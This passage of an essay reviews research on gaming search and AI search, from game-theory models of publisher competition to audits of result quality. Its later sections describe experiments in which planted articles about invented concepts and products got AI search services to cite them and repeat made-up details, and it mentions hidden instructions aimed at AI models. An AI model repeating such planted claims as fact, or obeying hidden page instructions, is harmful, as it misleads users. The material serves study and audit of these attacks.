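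Not all publishers were on the same side. PPC Land quotes the content strategist Lars Lofgren, who accused the Commission of defending large publishers' spam revenue while ignoring thousands of independent sites that had lost their traffic to algorithm changes. Small sites rarely have a reputation worth renting, so they gain if Google stops larger sites from renting out theirs.

Google also said eligible sites could take disputes to mediation after asking it to reconsider a penalty. *Regulating the Information Gatekeepers* had proposed a similar outside body, modelled on the one that settles domain name disputes. PPC Land notes that Google has not said which sites are eligible, who will mediate, or whether it will be bound by the result. Until it does, publishers cannot tell whether mediation will limit Google's power to define spam.

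### Deception by almost any standard

Gaming is still not just a matter of opinion. The Apollo-9 wristband did not exist, whatever weight a platform gives to detail or freshness. A reader who learns that a review was invented, that a seller secretly paid for it, or that the page contained hidden instructions to an AI model has good reason to feel deceived, even if the platform's rules allowed the practice.

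In a July 2026 survey of research on GEO, Martinez proposes four tests for separating optimisation from manipulation, and a practice must pass all of them:

- The facts and qualifications remain true after any rewriting.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs its reader and gives no hidden commands to a model.
- The publisher discloses its commercial interest and does not invent faults in competitors.

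The tests do not depend on whether the publisher wanted a higher rank, and a well-written page can still fail them. The table shows how they apply to some familiar practices.

| Practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a confusing page without changing its facts | Passes |
| Reviewing an invented product | Fails, because the facts and evidence are false |
| Hiding an instruction to recommend one brand | Fails, because it is a hidden command to the model |
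| Publishing an accurate article without saying that the brand paid for it | Fails, because the payment is undisclosed |
| Hosting an accurate, verifiable and clearly labelled sponsored section | Passes, although Google may still treat it as spam |

The last row shows where the European dispute remains difficult. A label shows readers who paid, but it does not settle whether the section should benefit from the newspaper's rank. An AI assistant may also repeat a sponsored article's claims without the label, leaving the user unaware of the payment even though the publisher disclosed it. Martinez warns that sponsored content may influence AI answers without the disclosure that ordinary advertising requires.

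True statements can also mislead through selection or repetition. Suppose 70 of a hotel's 100 guests were happy, and the hotel invites only those 70 to write reviews. Every review may be honest and verifiable, but together they leave out the other 30 guests. Similarly, a company could publish 500 accurate, labelled articles about one bicycle, and an assistant might treat the repetition as evidence of wide agreement. Each article could pass the four tests, because the tests apply to one page at a time.

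Someone also has to apply the tests, usually the platform. Martinez notes that a strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers that honestly describe their products, while a lenient one favours companies that can produce a lot of content. Martinez therefore recommends judging a filter by its false positives and its effects on competition and the variety of sources, as well as by how much manipulation it stops.

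## Does the competition between publishers ever settle?

Platforms often change their scoring rules, which gives publishers a reason to adapt. But publishers also respond to one another, so they might keep changing their pages even if the rules stayed the same. Researchers study this by holding the rule fixed and asking whether publishers reach an equilibrium, where none of them gains by being the only one to change.

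### Two publishers and a prize of 10

Suppose two publishers compete for the top result, which is worth 10. Each chooses a whole number of units of effort, at a cost of 1 per unit, and the one that makes more effort wins. If they tie, they split the prize. Both bear the cost of their effort, whether or not they win.

If both publishers start at zero, each earns 5. One can then move to 1 unit and earn 9. The other responds with 2 units and earns 8, and they keep overtaking each other until one is at 9 and the other at 8. The publisher at 8 loses 8. Overtaking again would take 10 units, the whole prize, so it does just as well to drop to zero. Once it does, the publisher at 9 can win with only 1 unit, so it cuts back and raises its earnings from 1 to 9. Its rival then returns with 2 units, and the cycle repeats.

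No pair of fixed choices is stable. In a tie, either publisher gains by adding one unit. If one publisher is ahead, the loser should drop to 0, the winner should then cut back to 1, and the loser should then move to 2.

The game does have an equilibrium if publishers choose at random. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each publisher picks its action according to fixed odds, and neither can gain by using different odds. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one such equilibrium. In one equilibrium of this game, each publisher chooses every number from 0 to 9 with equal probability. Against a rival who does this, a publisher who chooses 4 units wins 40% of the time and ties 10% of the time. It receives 4.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than the 4 units it put in. Every other choice from 0 to 9 also nets 0.5 on average,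 and choosing 10 nets nothing.

This fixes the probability of each choice, but the pages can keep changing. If the publishers made a new choice each week, each would change its effort in nine weeks out of ten, and together they would put in an average of 9 units of effort a week for a prize worth 10. Most studies of search therefore look for a pure equilibrium, in which each publisher chooses one page and keeps it.

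The cycle happens because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. If the publishers instead split the prize in proportion to their effort, and could choose fractions of a unit, they would settle at 2.5 units of effort each and keep 2.5 each.

### Why relevance ranking can lose information

Search engines generally rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant, a rule known as the probability ranking principle. This serves users well if publishers don't change their pages in response. *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*, an overview by researchers at the Technion in Israel, describes what can happen when they do. In its example, a page combines common information with facts that appear nowhere else. The publisher cares most about searches for the common information, for which the search engine ranks more focused pages higher. The publisher therefore deletes the unique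 facts, and nobody can find them any more.

For example, suppose 1,000 people a month search for advice on bicycle brakes and 50 search for advice on a rare wheel hub. Everyone reads only the top result. Two publishers can each write about brakes alone or cover both subjects. A page on brakes alone satisfies everyone who searches for brakes. A page on both satisfies 95% of the people who search for brakes and everyone who searches for the hub.

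If one publisher has written a page focused on brakes and the other a broader page that also covers the hub, the search engine does best to rank the focused page first for brake searches. The broader page then gets only 50 visits. Its publisher could get 500 by cutting the section on the hub and sharing the brake searches equally with its rival.

If the search engine puts the broader page first in a random 46% of brake searches, that page gets 510 visits, so its publisher keeps the section on the hub. The focused page gets 540 visits. Its publisher would get only 525 by covering both subjects, so neither publisher changes its page.

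| Situation | Satisfied brake searchers | Satisfied hub searchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ranking, before publishers respond | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Relevance ranking, after they respond | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Partly random ranking, after they respond | 977 | 50 | 1,027 |

The Technion researchers measure such losses by the "price of anarchy", which divides the greatest total benefit a game allows by the lowest in any equilibrium. In this example, the price of anarchy under relevance ranking is 1,050/1,000 = 1.05. The researchers found that relevance ranking remains optimal if each page covers a single topic and all publishers write equally well on every topic. It may not be optimal if pages cover several topics or publishers have different strengths, and some randomness in the ranking can then help.

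Randomness helps only if the pages it promotes are almost as good as the ones they displace. If the broader page satisfied just 80% of people searching for brakes, the total under random ranking would fall to 958, worse than under strict relevance ranking.

### Copying the winner

In these examples, publishers know the scoring rule. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues asked what publishers should do when they can see only past rankings. The researchers assumed that publishers believe each feature of a page has one best level, and that the score falls as the feature moves above or below it.

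If a losing page mentions a product three times and the winning page mentions it eight times, the best number must be more than three, so the loser might gain by adding mentions but not by removing them. Raifer and colleagues prove that if changes cost very little, publishers are in equilibrium when losers move towards the last winner and the winner changes nothing. In this equilibrium, each publisher minimises its regret, which is the largest possible gap between what it earns and what it would have earned had it known the ranking rule.

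They then ran a competition among 52 students in a search technology course. It covered 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet", and lasted eight rounds. Each student competed on three queries, usually against four others, by writing texts of up to 150 words. After each round, students saw how their rivals' texts had ranked, but the researchers never disclosed the scoring rule. High ranks earned extra credit towards the exam.

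The winner changed often. The most successful student won 11 of 24 times, and most students never stayed first for more than three rounds in a row. Texts that won after at least four straight losses had gradually become more like earlier winners, for example in how much of the query they contained. The winners' features stayed fairly stable on average. The students were therefore converging on one kind of text, even though the winner kept changing.

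This copying was regular enough to predict. For rounds in which a new student took first place, the researchers trained a program to pick the winner from how each text had changed, without giving it the scoring rule. It correctly classified 87.8% of texts as winners or losers. Labeling every text a loser would have been correct for 75.3%.

The share of texts that independent judges considered relevant generally fell over the eight rounds. Copying may not be the main reason, because from the second round the researchers rewarded students for departing from a relevant sample text, and some did so by adding irrelevant material.

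### Competing for several queries at once

When publishers compete for a single query and know the scoring rule, the competition has a simple stable outcome in which everyone writes the page that the rule scores highest. *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the competition may have no stable outcome when one page has to compete for several queries, because space devoted to one query is unavailable for the others.

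Suppose two publishers compete for three queries, and the rule scores a page highest for a query when 60% of the page's text is about that query. Publisher A starts with 60% of its page on the first query and 40% on the second. The publishers then take turns changing their pages, each time so that the one making the change wins two of the three queries.

| Move | Share of the new page on each query | Queries the new page wins |
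|---|---|---|
| B responds to A's first page | 0%, 50%, 50% | Second and third |
| A responds | 40%, 60%, 0% | First and second |
| B responds | 50%, 0%, 50% | First and third |
| A returns to its first page | 60%, 40%, 0% | First and second |

B can now repeat its first move, and the cycle continues. With n publishers, m queries and an ideal share of p, Nachimovsky and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists only if:

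p ≤ 1 / max{⌈2m/n − 1⌉, 1}

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For two publishers and three queries, the limit is 1/2, so there is no equilibrium at 60%. With three publishers, an equilibrium always exists, because each can specialise in a different query. Even when an equilibrium exists, publishers may not find it. The researchers give an example with an ideal share of one half in which two publishers always make their best possible replies and still cycle without settling. They warn of "a potentially endless document modification race".

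Their own competition involved 84 students, 30 topics with three queries each, and ten rounds. They ran four versions. Each used either an older kind of ranking software or the language model BERT, and either allowed or banned AI writing tools. Each contest had two or three students, and the other entrants were mostly bots that used GPT-3.5.

Losing texts again became more like winning ones. But this time the winners' features changed too, perhaps because a student who won one query kept editing to win the other two. About two-thirds of the texts that won any query won all three on their topic with the older software, but fewer than 9% did with BERT.

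Students who could use AI tools copied earlier texts less closely, although their work still resembled past winners more than past losers. Of the 44 prompts that students shared with the researchers, 24 included at least one winning text. More than 93% of the students' texts were relevant according to at least four out of five judges, so copying did not take most of them off topic. Ten rounds were too few to show whether the students would eventually have settled.

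### Which scoring rules settle

In *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023), each page is a point in a space, and a page is more relevant the closer it is to what the user wants. Publishers want to rank first without straying too far from what they originally wrote:

payoff = chance of ranking first − λ × distance from the original page

Here λ is how much the publisher minds changing its page. Strict relevance ranking always puts the closest page first, and under it some games with two publishers have no pure equilibrium. As in the contest for a prize of 10, each publisher keeps moving its page slightly closer than the other's until one does better by going back to its original page.

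Madmon and colleagues compared this with two gentler rules. One uses softmax, a formula that makes a page's chance of ranking first rise smoothly with its relevance. They found a case in which publishers can cycle forever under softmax, but almost all their simulations settled. The other is a linear rule for n publishers:

chance of ranking first = 1/n + a × (average distance of the other pages from what the user wants − this page's distance)

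Publishers provably always settle under this rule. A rival's move changes a publisher's chance of ranking first by the same amount whichever page the publisher chooses, so the publisher's best page stays the same. With two publishers, squared distances, λ = 0.5 and a at its largest permitted value, each publisher moves exactly halfway from its original page to what the user wants and stops there.

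The drawback is that *a* cannot exceed 1/*n*, or some pages could have a negative chance of ranking first. With 100 publishers, even a perfect page competing against 99 useless ones would rank first only 2% of the time. Madmon and colleagues accept that the rule suits niche subjects with few publishers.

An earlier model gave nearly the opposite result. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves that publishers always settle under relevance ranking, but may cycle under softmax or a rule that makes a publisher's chance of first place proportional to its quality. The two models differ in what a publisher can change. In the 2018 model, publishers choose which topic to write about, but their quality on each topic is fixed, so nobody can overtake a better publisher by trying harder. Relevance ranking therefore seems most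 likely to cause endless adjustment where publishers can keep making small changes to get ahead.

An example from the 2018 paper shows that competition can settle in a state that leaves readers worse off than they could be. Half of all users search for topic 1, 30% for topic 2 and 20% for topic 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first publisher's quality on these topics is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and the second publisher's is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. If both want as many readers as possible, the second publisher settles on topic 1 and the first on topic 2. The first publisher is twice as good at topic 3, but fewer people search for it. If a reader's benefit equals the quality of the page, the average benefit is 0.57. If publishers were rewarded for quality as well as readership, the first would choose topic 3, and the average would rise to 0.61.

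Copying can also leave users with many versions of the same page, so a platform might reward variety. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to do this. The first favours pages covering parts of a subject that higher-ranked pages neglect. If users' interests are spread evenly around a central point, every publisher's best choice is to write the same page, aimed at that point. If interests are lopsided, three publishers may never settle. The second favours pages that differ from those ranked above them. Two publishers then settle on different pages, but three may never settle.

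Reinman and colleagues also propose scoring each page by how much it would add for a user who has read the results above it. Under this scoring, at least one equilibrium always exists, although for some measures of benefit every publisher still writes the same page. The proof assumes that publishers earn exactly what users gain, so it doesn't cover publishers who profit from misleading users.

### Citations in AI search

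AI search changes the target. In ordinary search, publishers try to match what the user wants, which they do not control. In AI search, they also help to shape the answer that the system uses to decide whom to cite. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model this with a similar payoff:

payoff = share of the credit for the answer − λ × distance from the original page

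In one model of this competition, the system answers a question by averaging the pages closest to it, and can blend in what the language model already knows. The system then credits each page according to how close it is to the answer.

Suppose three publishers have pages at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line, and the answer is their average, 0.6. If all the credit goes to the page closest to the answer, the second publisher gets it. The first publisher then moves from 0.5 to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The average is now 0.65, so the first publisher takes all the credit. The second can take it back by moving to 0.675, and the third can then take it by moving to 0.6625. This can continue forever, with the pages becoming almost identical while the credit keeps moving from one publisher to another.

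Dekel and colleagues prove results for three ways of sharing credit:

| How the system shares credit | The answer uses every publisher's page | The answer uses only some pages |
|---|---|---|
| All to the closest page | Some games have no pure equilibrium | Some games have no pure equilibrium |
| Softmax | Publishers can cycle forever | Publishers can cycle forever |
| Linear rule | Publishers always settle | Publishers can cycle forever |

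Only one of the six combinations guarantees that the competition between publishers settles, and it is hard to achieve on the open web, where AI search retrieves a few pages out of millions. It could apply to a specialised service with a fixed set of sources.

The competition may settle most of the time even when it isn't guaranteed to. In simulations with five publishers whose pages all contributed to the answer, it settled every time under the softmax and linear rules, but rarely when one page got all the credit.

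Yet in most settings that unstable rule served users better, with answers more relevant to the question and citations more relevant to the answer. Publishers did worse under this rule because they had to change their pages more to win any credit. The main exception was when answers consisted entirely of publishers' material and used all five pages, where the unstable rule gave less relevant answers than the other two. Drawing on every page, as the guarantee requires, also tended to make answers less relevant because weaker pages influenced them.

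Madmon and colleagues found that instability could hurt users of ordinary search. In their simulations, some versions of softmax gave users more relevant results in the long run than strict relevance ranking did. A platform therefore has to test a stable rule to know whether it will be better or worse for users.

Both sets of simulations measure relevance by a document's distance from the user's question and don't measure truth, so a review of an invented wristband could count as perfectly relevant. They also don't count any harm to users from seeing different sources each time they ask.

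### New publishers and changing rules

Publishers therefore do not necessarily have to adapt indefinitely, even where the platform cannot measure quality perfectly. Under a fixed ranking rule, they may cycle forever or settle, depending on how the rule divides the reward and what publishers can change. Settling could still leave users with many copies of one page or with nobody writing about the subject they need.

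Most of these models also assume a fixed group of publishers. In practice, new ones keep arriving, and one newcomer can unsettle the rest, as the third publisher did under one of the rules that reward variety. A newcomer could also help the competition settle, as in the contest for three queries, where a third publisher made an equilibrium possible.

Platforms also change their rules. Google makes thousands of changes to search each year. Most are probably too small for a publisher to notice, but a large one can move the resting point before publishers reach it. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe one special case in which the number of moves needed to settle grows no faster than the square of the number of publishers, so 100 publishers could still need thousands of moves.

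Most of the models also assume that publishers know the scoring rule and respond only to the current situation. In Hu's repeated game, fear of retaliation can stop patient sellers from attacking at all, so looking further ahead may settle a contest that would otherwise cycle. None of these convergence results covers a contest in which the platform also keeps responding by revising its rule whenever it detects gaming.

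## Does gaming make the answers worse?

Publishers may serve users well or badly whether or not they ever stop adapting. Judging whether gaming does harm is easier if we separate three outcomes that people often confuse: how good the pages are, how closely rank follows quality, and what the user receives.

Suppose three pages answer the same question, with quality scores of 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, and the user reads only the top result.

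| What happens | Average quality | Does the best page rank first? | Quality the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games the ranking | 6.0 | Yes | 9 |
| The worst page games its way to the top | 6.0 | No | 3 |
| Every publisher neglects its page, which loses 2 points | 4.0 | Yes | 7 |
| The middle page improves to 8 and overtakes the best one | 6.7 | No | 8 |

The user loses most in the second row, although no page got worse. In the last row, the average page improves, but the user still loses a point. AI search can also give users worse answers without any page getting worse, because an assistant can choose a good page and then misreport it.

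### How gaming can correct a ranking

Search engines make mistakes even when nobody games them, and gaming can sometimes correct those mistakes, as Berman and Katona showed in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings* (2010). In their simplest case, two sites compete for one place. The search engine's error is equally likely to raise or lower each site's score, and is large enough to reverse their order. Without gaming, the better site loses only when the error lowers its score and raises its rival's, so it ranks first three-quarters of the time. If it is willing to spend more on gaming than its rival, it can also rank first in some of the remaining cases.

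A later version, Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, gives each site a score:

score = quality + α × effort + error

Here α is how effective gaming is, and effort reduces a site's payoff by half the square of the amount. Suppose the better site's quality is 0.2 higher, each site's error is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and α is 0.5. Winning the place is worth 1 or 2 to each site.

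| Situation | Chance that the better site ranks first |
|---|---|
| No gaming | 68% |
| Both sites gain equally from winning | 68% |
| The better site gains twice as much | 80% |
| The worse site gains twice as much | 46% |

Gaming improves the ranking when the sites that gain most from visitors are also the best ones. If two sites gain equally from visitors, their efforts cancel out and the money they spend is wasted. If the worse site gains more, users would be better off if the search engine ranked them at random.

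JCPenney may have been such a case. In the 2010 holiday season, the American retailer rose to the top of Google's results for searches such as [dresses] and [bedding], after a contractor used techniques that Google forbade. Google punished JCPenney, but the company did sell dresses, and some shoppers may have been as happy there as on the sites it displaced.

The condition fails when a site can earn more by misleading visitors than by serving them. Berman and Katona expected this when people shop for products they rarely buy twice and find hard to judge. They were more hopeful about news, because they thought sites with fake or copied stories could not attract advertisers. That now looks doubtful, since AI-written content farms offer hundreds of millions of ad slots a month.

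Berman and Katona also found in their 2013 paper that gaming favours the better site, even when the worse one earns more per visitor, if every site can afford to advertise on the results page and users can easily keep looking. The worse site gains nothing from ranking first, because users who land on it leave and find the better one through its advertisement. The better site gains from ranking first because it no longer has to pay for that advertisement. The search engine loses the payment, which they suggest is one reason search engines oppose SEO so strongly.

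This result assumes that users recognise quality as soon as they visit a site. Someone who cannot tell a real product test from an invented one will stop at the first review they find, and the mechanism will not protect them.

Gaming can also improve the ranking while making the pages worse. In the 2010 paper, Berman and Katona model two equally motivated sites that spend money first on content and then on gaming. If gaming is the cheaper way to raise a score, the sites may spend nothing on content. When the search engine's errors are large, this can happen even if improving content costs only a little more than half as much as gaming. Neither paper measured how many real markets meet the condition for gaming to help, and both models leave out how sites and search engines respond to each other over time.

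### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested a complaint previously based on anecdotes. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they repeatedly searched for the "best" product in 7,392 categories and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the queries through ChatNoir, a research search engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

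The researchers mostly measured what software could count, such as a page's length, headings, reading difficulty and repeated words. They also counted affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys something. These links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 41% from DuckDuckGo and 42% from Bing, but on only 18% of those from ChatNoir and about 2% of the whole collection.

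On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more text, and their wording was simpler and more repetitive. Many were lists of products with a little filler about each. The researchers also sorted the most common sites by hand. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often on Startpage, they classed four as spam, seven as review farms and only one as a specialist site that really tested products. The two people doing the sorting agreed about three-quarters of the time. When they disagreed, it was often about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm.

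These features are weak evidence of poor quality. A site that tests products carefully may also earn commissions, and longer texts repeat more of their words. ChatNoir's figure is lower partly because reviews made up 39% of its results, compared with 54% for Startpage and 59% for the other two. Bevendorff and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a user study of medical websites, in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages.

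The results also changed during the year. Google made eleven substantial updates, and spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of each one. Pages with affiliate links then slowly regained ground until the next update. Bing's results improved too. At the 95th percentile, the number of affiliate links on a page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Meanwhile, the average page's vocabulary became less varied on all the search engines.

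Bevendorff and colleagues wrote that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game", but their data fit a recurring struggle better than a steady decline. They acknowledged that Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the study. Google told Gizmodo, correctly, that the study "looked narrowly at product review content". More fundamentally, the study began in 2022, so it cannot show whether results were better ten years earlier. No one checked whether the recommended products were good, either.

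### What later studies of live systems found

A broader study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025), found a slight improvement. The researchers ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, once in October 2023 and twice in 2024. Only about a third of the pages returned for a query were still in its results five months later, but the average quality score of the websites rose from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score rates whole websites, so a poor sponsored page on a respected newspaper's site would count as high quality. The average could also hide problems with particular queries. Many queries that had once triggered Google's warning about unreliable results still returned low-quality sites after the warnings stopped.

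AI search makes it harder to infer from the ranking what answer a user gets. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 of Google's AI answers in March and April 2026. The websites cited in those answers had an average credibility score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary first page of results. But the top three ordinary results, which users are more likely to read, scored slightly higher than the AI answers' sources.

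The researchers then split the answers into 98,020 claims and found no support in the cited pages for 11% of them. Up to about half of these failures could have occurred because their software did not read social media and video pages. Citing credible sources did little to ensure that the claims were supported. Some errors therefore come from the model that writes the answer, so a study that blamed gaming for every wrong answer would overstate the harm.

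*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the product-review study. The audit put 117 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search in September 2026, three times each. Only 18% of all the products named in two ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both, though this is an underestimate because the answers used different names for the same product. ChatGPT's website and its programming interface, which researchers often use instead, shared an average of 12% of the sites they cited.

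The audit shows how easily a study could mistake ordinary variation for decline, although it did not measure whether the advice was good. If an assistant recommends a poor product in half of its answers, someone who asks once before and once after an algorithm change has a 25% chance of getting a good answer followed by a bad one, even if the change had no effect.

### A simulation of repeated rewriting

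*CHASE*, a simulation published in August 2026, measured all three outcomes together. The researchers took documents from six domains and used 20 queries in each, with five to ten documents competing for each query. They then ran 20 rounds of a four-stage loop:

1. **Rank.** A language model ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the researchers average the results.
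2. **Discriminate.** A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length and the number of quotations, and picks the five that best separate them.
3. **Rewrite.** A second language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions are to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. **Evaluate.** At the start and every five rounds after that, a third model grades each document from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

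The researchers then calculated the correlation between a document's grade and how closely it resembled the winners on the five features. A correlation of 1 would mean that the documents most like the winners were always the best, and 0 would mean no relationship.

They also had a model write answers from the documents. For retail, video games and books, they measured the share of recommended items that met the user's request. For the other domains, they measured how much of a checklist the answer covered. The table shows changes from start to finish.

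| Domain | Average quality | Correlation with quality | Change in the answer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.110 → 0.063 | −1 point |
| Video games | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.129 → 0.062 | Almost none |
| Books | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.022 → 0.004 | Almost none |
| Web questions | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.202 → 0.095 | −15 points |
| News | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.164 → 0.060 | −3 points |
| Debate | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.104 → 0.039 | +3 points |

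The correlation fell in every domain, by an average of 0.068. Average quality rose in retail, dropped noticeably in books and changed little elsewhere. The answers became clearly worse only for web questions. Repeated gaming therefore made the winning features a poorer guide to quality without making most of the documents much worse.

The average correlation was only 0.12 at the start, so resembling the winners was a weak sign of quality even before any rewriting. About four-fifths of the fall came in the first five rounds, and then the average fluctuated between 0.05 and 0.07. That looks more like an early loss than a steady decline, although 20 rounds are too few to be sure.

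To check whether rewriting alone caused the fall, the researchers repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen target features. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when documents imitated the winners. This suggests that the choice of target matters, which is also the reasoning behind proposals to reward checkable facts. The debate comparison is weak, however, because the random version started with a correlation of just 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

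The ranking model also stayed fixed. A real platform might notice that a feature had stopped indicating quality and give it less weight, or might change its rule and make matters worse. The simulated publishers were also unusually honest. An audit found invented material in only 3.4% of the rewrites, whereas someone promoting a nonexistent wristband has to invent everything. Finally, a language model graded the documents' quality. As a check, three people graded 60 of the documents, and their grades correlated with the model's at 0.58.

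### When sources copy one another

Imitation could harm users in a way that grading pages one at a time would miss. Suppose five reviewers independently judge which of two bicycles is better, and each is right 70% of the time. An assistant that follows the majority will be right 84% of the time. If four of the reviewers copy the fifth, the assistant will be right only 70% of the time. Each review is as accurate as before, but the assistant's answer is less reliable because it now rests on one independent opinion instead of five.

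The CHASE simulation produced little homogenization, although its name stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation". The researchers measured how similar in meaning the documents for each query were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity rose by at most 0.014 in five domains and fell by 0.011 in retail. One likely reason is that the rewriting model had to keep each document's facts while changing features such as its length or number of headings, so two reviews could adopt the same layout and still recommend different bicycles.

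Real publishers can copy claims as well as layouts, as happened in the network that Tang and colleagues traced. A user may then see many sources but little independent evidence. A study of variety should therefore count how many sources reached a claim independently, as well as measure how similar their wording is.

### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to follow live systems for years and have independent people judge the answers. Every month, they could ask the public version of each system the same questions and save the answers and the pages behind them. Judges who did not know the date or the system would then rate each page and answer. For product advice, they would have to check claims against evidence from outside the page, such as product tests. With those ratings, researchers could track all three outcomes separately.

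Robertson and colleagues also call for long-term studies, because platforms can make important changes without announcing them. Martinez recommends asking each question in several wordings, repeating it seven or eight times as a starting point, and having people check a sample of the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of satisfactory answers from 70% to 67%, researchers would need about 3,800 independent judgements in each period.

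A clear decline in answer quality could be caused by gaming, or by changes in the platform's model or the web itself. To isolate the effect of gaming, researchers could compare questions that attract a lot of it with similar ones that attract little. If the share of satisfactory answers fell by 8 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, gaming might explain the 6-point difference.

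A platform could run a stronger test by removing suspected gamed pages for a random half of its users and having judges rate the answers each half receives. Google already pays people to compare versions of its results. It could answer much of the question for its own search engine if it let outsiders design such a test and publish the findings.

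## Are AI systems that read the content harder to fool?

An algorithm that only counts links gives a careful bicycle review and an empty page the same score if both have the same links. A language model can read both pages and distinguish them, which is the main reason to hope that AI search will reduce gaming. The more accurately a platform measures quality, the closer a publisher must come to real quality to rank well, so faking it takes more work. At least one old trick, keyword stuffing, no longer worked when Aggarwal and colleagues tried it.

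The argument against this hope is that a model answering from the web depends on what publishers put there, and publishers can learn which kinds of pages it favours. Martinez describes a 2024 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which models received conflicting pages on the same question. The models strongly favoured pages that addressed the question directly, and directness often influenced them more than features people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Publishers can imitate a direct answer much more easily than they can imitate expertise.

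### Invented topics and crowded ones

Liu and colleagues recorded 17,211 citations to learn which sites ten AI search services prefer, then tested how easily an ordinary publisher can get into the answers. In April 2026, they published articles about three topics on nine platforms that these services often cite. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures that the researchers could recognise if an answer repeated them.

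One topic was a concept the researchers had made up. Within seven days, eight of the ten services cited their articles about it. The other topics were an opinion on a subject people already discuss and an invented product, which the researchers asked about as a shopper would.

| Topic | Services that cited the articles | Answers with a citation | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
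| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a service first cited the articles. Across all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

An invented concept is the easiest case because nothing else on the web discusses it, so the planted page is the most relevant one available and nothing in the model's training data contradicts it. An ordinary search engine would probably return the same page, but the user would see an unfamiliar article by an unknown author. An AI assistant may restate the article's claims as fact. When someone asks which product to buy, the planted page has to compete with pages about real products. Liu and colleagues caution that their three topics also differed in other ways, so competition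 may not explain the whole gap.

They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or repeated detail.

The choice of site also mattered. In five comparisons, Liu and colleagues placed one article on a site that AI services often cite and a closely matched article on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog earned no citation within a week. Because the articles were so similar, the difference probably came from the sites, which suggests that the services' ability to read the text did little to offset the advantage of an often-cited site.

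As a test, the researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor delivered 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao was citing one of the posts and repeating its invented details. The test shows that this method is cheap and open to anyone, but not how often it works, because it was a single purchase on a topic with no competing pages.

Early in 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then presented his invented talent as real, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The topic was easy to dominate because it had almost no search interest, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

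A new deodorant faces far more competition, but Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. This one success shows that such a trick can work in a crowded market, but not how often it would fail.

### Why advice on winning citations often fails

Both honest and dishonest publishers have found AI search harder to influence than GEO marketing suggests. The "up to 40%" gain that Aggarwal and colleagues found applied only to pages already supplied to the model, and it came at the expense of other pages. For example, adding references to a page raised the fifth source's share by 115% but lowered the first source's share by 30%.

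C-SEO Bench, a 2025 test by Puerto and colleagues that Martinez summarises, tried such methods more widely, on about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents. Of 54 combinations of a rewriting method and a subject area, only three produced a significant improvement, and none of those involved answering questions. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold without correction, chance would produce one or two such improvements. Several methods worsened a page's position. Moving a page nearer the top of the material the model reads did more than most rewrites. The gains also shrank as more publishers adopted the same method, much as the gains from manipulation did in the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Nestaas and colleagues.

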